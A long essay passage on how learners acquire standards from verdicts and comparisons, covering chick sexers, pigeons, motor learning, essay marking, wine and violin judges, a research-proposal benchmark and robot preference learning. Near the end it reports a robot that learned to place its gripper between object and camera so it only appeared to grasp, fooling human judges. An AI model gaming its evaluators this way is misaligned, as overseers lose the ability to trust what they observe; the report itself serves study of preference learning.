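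The pupils who saw only finished flakes had a rough standard for judging flakes and plenty of flint, but 97 of every 100 blows failed to produce a usable flake. Even among the pupils who had spoken lessons, 90 of every 100 blows failed. A learner can thus recognise a good flake long before being able to make one reliably, and speech alone does not close this gap. Morgan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were taught to make a more advanced tool through either speech or gestures. Those who had spoken lessons copied the instructor's technique more accurately but lacked the skill to carry it out, and their tools were no better than the gesture group's.

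The benefits of teaching also faded quickly. By the fifth person in a chain, the chance of a usable flake per blow was about the same in every condition. Tutors' statements about the platform angle soon became inaccurate, while their advice about where on the edge to strike lasted longer. Five minutes is very little time for a skill that can take decades to master, and the differences might shrink with longer practice. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* also notes that each condition included only six to eight lessons from a trained tutor, and expresses less confidence in the advantage of speech.

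No condition tested approval by itself. Tutors who could gesture were free to nod or shake their heads, but they could also point to the place to strike. Morgan and colleagues suggest that simple positive or negative reinforcement works considerably better than observation alone. But their data can't separate the effect of these head movements from that of pointing, and the largest rise in the share of usable flakes came in the condition that added neither.

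The experiments drew on a hypothesis about how human culture began. According to most theories, our ancestors' culture started to accumulate when they became better at imitation. Castro and Toro (2004), in *The evolution of culture*, argue that better imitation was necessary but not enough, and that the decisive step was the ability to approve or disapprove of what one's children had learned. A parent needs only judgment to disapprove of a child's eating a certain berry, and that disapproval can save the child from finding out by getting ill.

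The support for the hypothesis is mostly theoretical. *Cultural transmission and the capacity to approve or disapprove of offspring's behaviour* presents a mathematical model with four types of individual. All of them learn by trial and error, but they differ in whether they also imitate, judge their offspring, do both or do neither. Such a model can show under what conditions judging offspring would spread, but not whether those conditions held among our ancestors. The stone-knapping experiment would have tested how much approval conveys if it had included a sixth group whose tutors could only nod or shake their heads.

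### Chicks and tissue samples

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, about a month before the birds look different on the outside. Professional sexers squeeze open the chick's vent and glance at a bump the size of a pinhead. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, so the skill looks like a clear case of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

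In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) put much of the skill of chick sexing into words. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part he looked at in a set of pictures. In the circled parts, they saw that the bump was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. The professionals they interviewed had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked, and none remembered seeing such a diagram.

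The researchers then asked people who knew nothing about chicks to classify 18 pictures, and they got 60.5% right. Some of them spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and then scored 84%. Others took the test again without reading the sheet and did slightly worse. Five professionals averaged 72%.

The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from an article on rare and difficult types, and a photograph doesn't let the sexer press on the bump to see how its shape changes. All five professionals misjudged one picture in which the camera angle made a concave bump look convex. The novices had also learned nothing about handling a chick. But their errors suggest that they had learned to use much the same feature as the professionals. Before the novices read the sheet, the correlation between how hard they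 found each picture and how hard the professionals found it was 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. Afterwards it was 0.82.

Much of what the professionals could not explain was therefore the kind of relational tacit knowledge that goes unstated because nobody has noticed it. They had learned it slowly from verdicts on live birds, and estimated that they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy. A professional handles a million birds a year, so even at a tenth of that rate, a trainee would have handled 20,000 chicks in that time.

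The written rule does not replace all of this training. The professionals needed another two to six years to reach their best accuracy, about 99.4%, and spent much of that time learning rare types that the rule doesn't fit. The last few percentage points mattered at one hatchery, which paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer with 95% accuracy would have owed it 80 cents per hundred chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers recognise the rare types by their resemblance to birds they remember, and that an album of labelled pictures could have taught these types faster too.

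Pigeons offer a stricter test of what verdicts can convey, because nobody can explain anything to them. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues showed pigeons magnified images of human breast tissue, some benign and some cancerous. The bird classified each image by pecking one of two coloured buttons. It got food if it was right, and saw the same image again without getting food if it was wrong. After 15 days of 144 scored trials each, four birds had improved from chance (50%) to about 85% accuracy.

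To check whether the birds had memorised the images, the researchers mixed in new ones and gave food for either answer, so the birds could not learn from the test. The birds classified 85% of the new images correctly, against 87% of the familiar ones. Cancerous samples tended to be darker, so the researchers trained another four birds on images with matched colour and brightness. These birds also learned but did worse on new images, though still better than chance. The first group had evidently relied partly on colour.

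About two thousand verdicts were enough for the birds to learn a perceptual distinction that people usually need considerable training to master. The images differed in the relevant way, the birds could see the difference, and the correct answer did not depend on unrecorded circumstances.

Four other birds were trained to tell benign from malignant lumps in breast X-rays, a task radiologists also find difficult. After 80 days, two of them classified about 80% of the training images correctly and the other two about 60%. On new images all four did no better than chance, so they had learned verdicts on the training images but not the standard behind them. Each bird had trained on only 20 images, so the experiment does not show whether the birds were unable to see the difference or had too few examples to find it. In either case, more verdicts on the same 20 images would not have helped.

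### Success, failure and the size of the error

The amount of information in the feedback matters more when the learner has to produce something than when it only has to peck to identify cancer. Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results* describes a classic experimental design, used by Trowbridge and Cason in 1932, in which blindfolded people try to draw a line three inches long. Some hear nothing about the result, some hear only whether the line was correct, and others hear how many eighths of an inch it was too long or too short.

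Suppose a person knows only that the right length is one of 16 possibilities, an eighth of an inch apart, and can draw any of them at will. They need one correction if they hear the size and direction of their error, but eight or nine attempts on average if they hear only "right" or "wrong". With pairwise comparison, they need four well-chosen pairs, because when a teacher says which of two lines is closer to the right length, the answer shows which side of their midpoint the right length is on. All of these figures are too low for real people, who can't draw an exact length at will.

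*Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage* (Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, 2015) compared the two kinds of feedback in 60 young adults, who reached towards a target without being able to see their arm. Over 320 attempts, the correct direction moved 15° away from the visible target. One group of 20 saw a cursor that showed where each reach had gone. The other two groups found out only whether each reach had succeeded.

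In one of these groups, as in the cursor group, the correct direction moved by only 1° every 20 attempts. Without such small steps, people might have learned nothing from feedback on success and failure. A reach counted as successful if it came within 5.7° of the correct direction. If that direction had jumped by 15° at once, a person whose reaches scattered around the old direction with a standard deviation of 3° would have succeeded about once in a thousand attempts.

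In the other group, a reach counted as a success if it went further in the required direction than the average of that person's last ten reaches and did not overshoot the final zone. This is close to a pairwise comparison between the new reach and earlier ones. About half of all reaches will beat the recent average, so the verdicts stay informative even when the learner is far from the goal, unlike verdicts based on a fixed standard that a beginner never meets.

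On average, all three groups ended within the final target zone. When the feedback stopped, the two groups that had learned from success and failure kept more of what they had learned than the cursor group. This advantage may depend on the task. *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward* found that the two kinds of feedback worked equally well when people matched the position of an unseen hand to a target, with no difference in retention.

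Therrien and colleagues also modelled how people learn from such verdicts. In the model, each reach has three parts:

reach = aim + exploration + noise

Variation counts as exploration if the learner's motor system keeps track of it, and as noise otherwise. After a success, the learner adds that attempt's exploration to the aim, and after a failure the aim stays the same. So without exploration, the aim never changes, however many verdicts the learner gets.

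Noise does harm because it can make a good attempt fail and a bad one succeed. Suppose the learner is aiming at 4°, which is also her recent average, and needs to get to 15°. On one attempt she explores 2° further, but noise pulls her hand back by 3°. She lands at 3° and fails, so she learns nothing from exploring in the right direction. On the next attempt she explores 1° in the wrong direction, but noise pushes her hand forward by 3° and she lands at 6°. This counts as a success because it is above her recent average, so her aim moves back to 3°.

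The model fits results from 12 people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. They explored about as much as healthy people of the same age, but their movements were noisier and they learned less from success and failure. They did retain what they learned this way. When a cursor guided them instead, they reached the target but returned almost to their starting point once the cursor disappeared.

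In *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals*, Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2018) tested the effects of undeserved and missing approval separately. They added random errors to the recorded reaches of 11 healthy people before judging them. With a large amount of added noise, these people received success signals on 45.8% of attempts, but about a quarter of the signals were undeserved, and learning slowed. For ten other people, the researchers withheld some earned success signals and gave no undeserved ones. These people received signals on only 33.8% of attempts but learned about as well as they did under normal feedback. Undeserved approval thus slowed learning, while missing approval had no detectable effect, although a group of ten may be too small to reveal a slight one.

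If the same is true of learning from comparisons, that is another reason to let judges call a tie, because a judge who must choose between two equally bad loaves gives one of them undeserved approval.

In *Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task*, Nardi, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an ordinary skill. Thirty-two people played pool with a real cue and ball while wearing virtual-reality headsets, which gradually shifted the ball's apparent path by 5° over 150 shots. In one session, players saw the cue ball roll but not whether the shot succeeded. In the other, the balls vanished when the player struck, and a successful shot triggered a standard recording of a ball going in. Players corrected for the whole shift in both sessions. When they saw only success or failure, they changed their aim much more after a miss, as one would expect if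 they had to search for the right aim. The researchers had to count a wider range of shots as successful in that session to make learning feasible.

The limits of feedback that reports only success or failure are clearer in less favourable conditions. In *Motor Experts Care about Consistency and Are Reluctant to Change Motor Outcome*, people aimed a ball at a target 30 centimetres wide, and those who learned only whether they had hit it made larger errors over 100 attempts than those who could see where the ball went. *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors* mentions an earlier experiment with a shift in three dimensions, in which learning from success and failure did not work. When a movement can go wrong in more ways, the learner has more to vary and fewer of the variations succeed, and kneading dough can go wrong in far more ways than pointing an arm.

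People also seem to use feedback that only tells them whether they succeeded mainly when they have no better information. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* describes an experiment by Izawa and Shadmehr in which everyone received a signal for hitting the target, but some saw more of their path than others. In Izawa and Shadmehr's model of the results, people relied more on the signal as the visual information got worse.

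### Students learning a marking standard

University teachers often give students a list of marking criteria, such as coherence and range of vocabulary. A student who can't yet recognize a coherent essay learns little from reading that essays should be coherent. The education researcher Royce Sadler has argued that examples "convey messages that nothing else can", and that the quality of a text is more than the sum of the qualities on such a list.

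Rust, Price and O'Donovan (2003) spent two years testing a workshop that combined explanation with practice. They concluded in *Improving Students' Learning by Developing their Understanding of Assessment Criteria and Processes* that it could improve students' learning. ASKE's guide for teachers, *Assessment literacy grading sample work*, sets out the steps. Small groups agree on grades for sample assignments and present their reasons. The tutor compares these reasons with the criteria and explains each criterion. The groups then reconsider their grades, and the tutor hands out marked copies with comments. Three weeks later, students submit their own work with a self-assessment on the same mark sheet.

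The workshop gives students examples, criteria, discussion and an expert's verdicts in one session, so its success does not show which of them mattered. *The use of exemplars and student discussion to improve performance* reports that examples alone were not enough to improve students' short written answers, and that students also needed to practise writing answers and marking other people's.

In *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2018) tested pairwise comparison more directly. Forty business students in Belgium spent 30 minutes judging essays from a set of ten by the previous year's students, then wrote their own. Half scored each essay on four criteria, while the other half saw the essays in pairs and chose the better one. The students who compared essays commented relatively more on content and structure when suggesting improvements.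 Their own essays were somewhat better, but with 20 students in each group the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The result suggests that comparing whole essays directs students' attention to larger matters than a checklist does. It is weaker evidence on whether comparisons can convey a standard without words, because the students who compared essays also had the list of criteria. A change in what students notice may take longer than one lesson to affect how they write.

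Evidence from other subjects is more encouraging. Bouwer and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, medical students who compared X-rays of diseased patients with normal X-rays later did better on a diagnostic test than students who had studied only X-rays of diseased patients. In the other, 11- and 12-year-olds who saw both good and bad stories wrote better stories than those who saw only good ones. In both experiments, the students who did better had seen examples that differed in the quality they were supposed to learn.

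Comparison does not always help, however. In *Learning from comPA(I)Ring exemplars* (Mombaers, Van Gasse and De Maeyer, 2024), 77 secondary-school pupils studied example texts to learn what makes a good argumentative text. Some read the texts one at a time, while others compared two similar texts, two with a single crucial difference, or two that differed in many ways. Pupils who read single texts and those who compared similar texts both improved, and comparing texts was no better overall than reading them one at a time.

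Mombaers and colleagues also discuss a review of research across many subjects, which found that comparing similar cases usually works better than studying them separately. Comparison worked best when learners looked for what the cases had in common, and looking only for differences was counterproductive. Choosing the better of two essays directs attention to their differences, so a student may make many such choices without working out what good essays share.

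In both writing studies, the students examined the examples themselves, but they did not have to infer a standard from an expert's choices between pairs, as a reward model does. The trainee chick sexers and the pigeons came closer, since they learned from feedback, but that feedback judged their own answers about single items. To test pairwise feedback directly, a researcher could give one group of students a few hundred pairs of essays marked with a teacher's choices, a second group the same pairs unmarked, and a third the teacher's written criteria. All three groups would then predict the teacher's choices on new pairs, to measure how much judgment they had acquired, and write an essay, to measure how much of it they could use.

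## How far expert judges agree

The chick sexers, pigeons and pool players learned from verdicts on questions that had right answers. Developers of AI systems usually pool the choices of many judges on questions that have no right answer to check against. Pooled comparisons can convey a shared standard only if the judges have one. If ten bakers favour ten different styles of loaf, a learner trained on all their verdicts will learn an average that matches none of their preferences.

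A judge is *consistent* if she makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. Two judges *agree* if they choose the same item. A choice is *correct* if it matches some fact that doesn't depend on the judges, such as the sex of a chick. Even a whole profession of consistent judges can agree on a wrong choice. Agreement and correctness are more closely linked for collective knowledge, because the townspeople's own reactions determine what counts as a good loaf in their town.

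The *agreement rate* is how often two judges, or one judge on two occasions, choose the same item from a pair. Judges who tossed coins would agree on 50% of pairs. Suppose judges share a standard but are sometimes careless, so each independently picks the better item 80% of the time. Two of them will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A learner that recovered the standard perfectly would match any one judge 80% of the time, more often than the judges match one another.

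But two judges picked at random would also agree 68% of the time if four fifths of all judges always chose one item and the rest always chose the other. Asking some judges the same question twice would show whether they have lasting differences or answered carelessly.

### Marking by comparison

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from education, where teachers have used comparisons to grade work. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927. Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter around a fixed value in a bell curve, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of both items scatter independently and by the same amount, with standard deviation σ, then:

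distance between the items = z × σ√2

Here z is the share of judges who chose the first item, converted into a position on the bell curve. If 73% of judges prefer one essay to another, z is 0.61 and the essays are 0.87σ apart. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve that is easier to calculate with.

Teachers can grade essays this way without a marking scheme. They look at two essays at a time and say which is better, and a program fits a score to each essay. Alastair Pollitt, who promoted the method in Britain, reported a reliability of 0.96 for primary-school children's writing in 2012. Reliability here estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects lasting differences between the essays, with 1 meaning all of it. San Verhavert and colleagues reviewed many such exercises in 2019 and found that a reliability of 0.70 took about 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work,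 and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

The method also works for assessing understanding in mathematics. Ian Jones and Lara Alcock (2014) gave 194 first-year undergraduates a written test on a calculus concept, then had them compare one another's answers without being given any criteria. The researchers randomly divided the student judges into two groups and fitted separate scores for each. The two sets of scores agreed well with each other and with scores from experts' comparisons. The students evidently had largely the same standard for mathematical explanation.

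Reliability can be high even when individual judges agree only loosely. If any two judges' marks correlate at only 0.4, the average mark from 20 judges will still correlate at 0.93 with the average from another 20, because individual quirks cancel out. Preference learning also combines many judges, so it benefits in the same way. But it recovers only what the judges have in common, so a minority's different standard is lost along with their careless errors.

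Pollitt's figure came from *adaptive* comparative judgement, in which the program uses the results so far to choose each new pair, mostly matching essays with similar scores. This saves comparisons, but it can overstate reliability. If judges choose at random between 16 equally good essays, eight will win in the first round and eight will lose. If the program then compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the only comparisons between the two groups will be those from the first round, all won by the same group. The fitted scores will put all eight winners above all eight losers, and no later comparison will show that the gap is due to chance.

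In 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing could produce a respectable reliability coefficient even when judges chose at random. Pollitt disputed how large the effect is in practice. Jones and Alcock's check avoids the problem because two separate groups of judges choosing at random would produce unrelated scores. The high reliability figures from adaptive systems are therefore weak evidence that judges share a standard, unless a second group of judges has reproduced the scores.

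### Three glasses from one bottle

Wine judges did much worse on a test of consistency. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of a competition in which panels of four experts each tasted a flight of 30 wines. Three of the glasses came from the same bottle, but the judges didn't know this. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% gave all three glasses scores within the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

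Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owns a small winery, had noticed that his wines won medals at some competitions and nothing at others. He then compared results across competitions. About 75% of the wines that entered five competitions and won at least one gold got no award in at least one of the others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. He acknowledged that wineries might have sent different samples to different competitions, but that can't explain the results for the three glasses from one bottle. Experience doesn't seem to make judges more consistent either. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a test that judges pass by giving similar scores to identical wines. Few passed, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine trade.

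These judges scored wines one after another, so they had to keep a scale in mind through 30 glasses. They might be more consistent if they tasted two wines side by side. But no change of format would help them choose between wines they can't tell apart, and a learner would need a great many judgments to detect any preference in such noisy data.

### Old violins and new ones

Many violinists believe that the instruments of Antonio Stradivari and his Italian contemporaries have qualities that no new violin can match. *The Indianapolis Experiment*, from Joseph Curtin Studios, describes a test of this belief, published in 2012 by the acoustician Claudia Fritz, the violin maker Joseph Curtin and others. In a darkened hotel room, 21 players wearing welders' goggles tried three new violins, two Stradivaris and a Guarneri. A dab of scent under each chinrest masked any telltale smell, and the researchers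 who handed over the violins did not know which was which.

The players first compared nine pairs of violins, with a minute on each violin. Every pair contained one old and one new violin, though the players didn't know this. On average they chose the old one in 3.7 of the nine pairs. They picked five of the six violins about equally often and the sixth, a Stradivari, less than half as often. They then had 20 minutes with all six, and eight of the 21 players chose an old violin to take home. When the researchers asked whether the chosen violin was old or new, three players answered correctly, seven were wrong and seven had no idea.

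Critics objected to the hotel room and the short trials, so the researchers organised a larger test near Paris. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, ten soloists had two 75-minute sessions, one in a concert hall. Six chose a new violin for an imaginary tour. Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris* reports that 33 of their 69 guesses about the violins' age were correct.

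*Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) tested audiences. A soloist behind a screen played a short passage on one violin, then on another, then repeated both. The 55 listeners in Paris and 82 in New York judged that the new violins carried better in the hall. Only the New York listeners were asked which violins they preferred, and they preferred the new ones. In a separate test in Paris, 39 listeners guessed the age of seven violins, and 122 of their 273 guesses (45%) were right.

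Curtin sells new violins, as National Geographic's *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* points out, but the blinding should have prevented this from affecting the results. The small number of violins in each test is a more serious limitation. The test format may also have affected the results. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* argues that listeners at live tests forget the first sound before they hear the second, and that nobody matches the violins' loudness. It reports that Stradivaris did better when listeners could switch freely between recordings.

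*A listening experiment comparing the timbre of two Stradivari with other violins* (Rozzi, Voltini and Antonacci, 2022) reports a test in which 70 violin makers and students from Cremona compared four violins with a reference violin while a player behind a curtain performed scales. The researchers used repeated comparisons to identify 55 listeners who judged more reliably than chance. Of these, 43 gave the same Stradivari their top score for pleasantness, though some scored another violin equally high. The reference was also a Stradivari, and listeners rated it about the same as a violin made in 1917. The listeners therefore largely agreed in preferring one violin, but they did not prefer Stradivari violins in general.

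In these tests, experts were much better at telling which violins they liked than at hearing a violin's age. In *Perceptual evaluation of violins* (Saitis, Giordano and colleagues, 2012), 20 experienced players in dark glasses ranked eight violins worth between $1,300 and $65,000, five times in one session and five times in another several days later. The similarity between two rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), averaged 0.90 for the same player and 0.02 for different players. The 0.90 may overstate how consistent the players were, since the similarity between two of a player's rankings was most often between 0.5 and 0.8. Even so, each player clearly judged by a standard that the others did not share.

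The players did seem to share a vocabulary. In a follow-up study, *Perceptual evaluation of violins*, Saitis (2015) found that they agreed on wanting a rich sound but differed over which violins sounded rich. Interviews alone would have suggested a common standard. A learner trained on one player's comparisons could have learned that player's taste, but if trained on everyone's, it would have rated the violins nearly equal.

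Agreement was much higher in New York, where the two soloists' preferences matched the audience's almost 90% of the time. That figure comes from only 18 verdicts, and it compares the soloists with an average of many listeners, which hides differences between individuals. The violins in New York also differed noticeably in how well their sound carried. Saitis and colleagues had left out student-level violins because players in a pilot study consistently told them apart from better ones. Players seem to agree about large differences in quality but disagree about which good instruments they prefer.

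Listeners may sometimes hear little difference between the things they are asked to judge. *Developing methodologies to study perceived sound qualities of violins* (2025) reports that players adapt so quickly to make their own sound that listeners may not notice when a player changes violins. The researchers avoided this problem by recording the force of the strings on the bridge during one performance and calculating the sound each violin would have made from it. Of the three methods they tried, this one brought out the differences between violins best. Comparisons of live performances could therefore make a listener's standard look vaguer than it is.

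The failed guesses about age also suggest hiding the labels when collecting comparisons. If judges could see them, they might nearly always choose the Stradivari, and a learner trained on those choices could appear to have learned how a good violin sounds when it had learned only which maker's name people respect.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two requirements for skilled intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

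Chick sexers meet both requirements, since the birds differ visibly and an instructor can check each answer. Wine judges get plenty of practice, but they usually aren't told afterwards when three of their glasses came from the same bottle. Violinists hear how an instrument sounds, but they nearly always know what it is, so they rarely find out whether they could tell its age by ear. Years of experience are therefore a weak reason to choose a judge, and it is more useful to ask what feedback the person got.

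The two requirements concern judgments that can turn out to be wrong. A player who likes a particular violin isn't making a prediction, and a learner can acquire the preference whether or not anyone else shares it. Many of the judgments that developers most want to teach a model combine prediction and preference. When a scientist says that one research plan is better than another, she is partly predicting what will work and partly saying what she thinks is worth knowing.

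### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected judgments of this mixed kind in *TASTE* to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI. Nobody knows which proposals would have turned out best, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them, four to each question. Each judge first worked alone, scoring the proposals from 1 to 5 and reporting weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and everyone could revise their scores. The timetable allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion.

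To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. These are the results for proposals that answered the same question:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
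| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement from 53% to 68% comes from comparing all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, that difference could easily be due to chance.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues were even more selective, keeping only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92. Other researchers' scores agreed with the answer key on 77% of these.

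The 77% figure describes agreement on the clearest cases. Four researchers judging three possible pairs for each of 45 questions gave about 540 individual verdicts on proposals that answered the same question, and 18 of these reached the benchmark. The selection did not depend on whether the other researchers agreed, so it was fair in that respect. But the figure ranged from 70% to 82% depending on how surplus pairs were chosen for removal, and it was about 70% without the four most common proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. For most pairs, the scores for the two proposals may also have come from different people. Where one person had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 pairs.

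In an additional experiment without such filtering, researchers compared AI-written proposals with rewordings of human-written ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split may just as well have been noise as a sign that the two kinds were equally good.

### How the models did

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answer key on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most others were close to 50%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Models often judged proposals by how well they answered their questions, despite instructions to ignore this, and that error accounted for much of Fable 5's shortfall. When it could see the questions, Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different questions, compared with 76% for the researchers, but only 31% on the 18 pairs written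 for the same question.

Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' judgments on other proposals, including scores, rankings and written comments. These examples contain more information than pairwise comparisons, yet they didn't reliably help. Adding them to the written instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, models often relied on crude rules about what a particular researcher liked. One model wrote that a researcher marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data and seldom gave a 4. Such rules may well be true of that researcher, but they are little help in judging whether a new proposal would make AI safer. The models read the examples in their instructions and were not trained on them, so the result does not show what preference learning on a larger set would achieve.

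The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a partner before giving their final scores and the models worked alone. Although the models did worse, the benchmark doesn't show that they have worse judgment than a researcher working alone. Models can reason for longer instead, and Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but longer reasoning can't supply facts that only a colleague would know.

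### What the discussions changed

Transcripts of the conversations give some idea of what the researchers learned from each other. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found the text confusing. In 9% one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Knowledge of such work is relational tacit knowledge, which a partner can pass on in a sentence. The two largest groups reflected more fundamental differences, with 23% coming from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

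Discussion can quickly clear up a misreading, but it may not resolve deeper disagreements. In one conversation, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. By the end, each understood the other's reasons, but their rankings had hardly changed.

Partners might also have created a standard together that neither had held before, but that alone would not explain higher agreement with the other pair, who took no part in the conversation. If discussion did improve confident judgments, it more likely did so by correcting errors or reminding people of things that researchers in the field already accept.

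The judgments may instead have hardly improved. Agreement rose for strong confidence but fell for weak and medium confidence, as one would expect if the conversations mainly taught researchers which of their opinions were controversial. A researcher who found that a colleague disagreed might keep the same preference but report less confidence in it, leaving the easier cases in the confident group. Baig and colleagues checked whether averaging the partners' original scores would have worked as well. It gave 57% agreement, so pooling opinions doesn't explain the rise. But the check started from the judgments that were confident before the discussion, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that agreement rose because different judgments were in the confident group afterward.

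Even re-sorting would be useful to a developer, who could keep the confident comparisons and discard the rest. But when a conversation changes a judge's mind, the comparison records only the new choice. If a researcher reverses a preference after hearing a sentence about an earlier paper, the learner receives the reversed preference but no information about the paper.

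## Machines trained on comparisons of bodily performance and sensation

A cyclist knows how to stay upright and what the start of a fall feels like. Both are somatic knowledge in Collins's sense. Any observer can compare two attempts at a movement, but only the person who feels two sensations can compare them, so everyone else has to rely on that person's choices.

### A simulated backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied learning from comparisons to much harder tasks than anyone had before. Its best-known experiment used Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso, one leg and three motorised joints. The researchers wanted it to do backflips.

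Hopper began by moving at random. From time to time the program showed a judge two clips of Hopper's movements, each one or two seconds long, and the judge picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The judge could also call a tie or decline to compare. The program fitted several reward models to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating a clip's score as the sum of the scores of its moments. It then showed the judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Meanwhile, the program trained Hopper to move in ways that raised its score, and the new attempts supplied new clips.

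After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another. The researchers, who knew the system well, made these comparisons themselves. But for most of the standard robot tasks in the same paper, contractors made the comparisons after reading only a sentence or two of instructions. With 700 of the contractors' comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score.

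OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The judges watched 1,800 clips totalling at most an hour, so they saw very little of this practice. Their choices conveyed what a backflip looks like, but Hopper learned to control its joints by trial and error, much as people learned to correct their reaches when they heard only whether each one had succeeded. No judge knew when or how hard the knee should push, and nobody could have demonstrated it, because no person has a body like Hopper's.

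Hopper's reward model also had better information than the judges, who watched video. Its input was the simulator's exact record of the robot's position, speed and motor commands. By contrast, the baker's distant learner had only a photograph of a loaf that the baker had handled and tasted.

Part of the judges' standard could have been put into words. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, which mainly rewarded backward rotation and gave extra credit for height. The rule produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. This suggests the comparisons conveyed something about grace that the rule left out, although the people who judged the first backflip more elegant were on the team that trained it.

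Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training. In the video game Pong, a program trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Clips from the start of training contain no such rallies, so the comparisons could not have covered them. The program needs new comparisons as it learns, because each new ability makes new mistakes possible.

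The method also works on real machines when most of what matters is visible. In *POLAR* (2022), people watched a two-legged robot walk in two ways and said which was better. Their choices tuned the robot, and a powered artificial leg, to walk stably, efficiently and naturally. Engineers usually do this tuning by hand, which takes a lot of work.

### What the camera misses

One of OpenAI's robots was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The judges rewarded this because they could not see depth. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene that made depth easier to estimate.

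*TaRL* (2026) points out that robots can learn rewards from video in several ways, including from comparisons of filmed movements, but that all of them leave grip firmness and applied force largely unobserved. It proposes learning the reward from demonstrations recorded with touch sensors instead.

A large difference in grip force can be hard to see, as an experiment in *TAC-LOCO* (2026) suggests. A four-legged robot had to keep hold of an object with a gripper. Its designers wrote the reward by hand, with separate terms for holding the object, preventing slips and using moderate force. When they removed the force term, the robot held the object about as well but gripped it almost twice as hard, with an average of 24.8 newtons instead of 13.1, although the gripper closed only about 2.5 millimetres further. No human judges took part, but a judge comparing films of the two grips would have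 had little except those 2.5 millimetres to go by. Damage to a soft object, such as a bruise on a ripe peach, would appear too late to affect the comparison.

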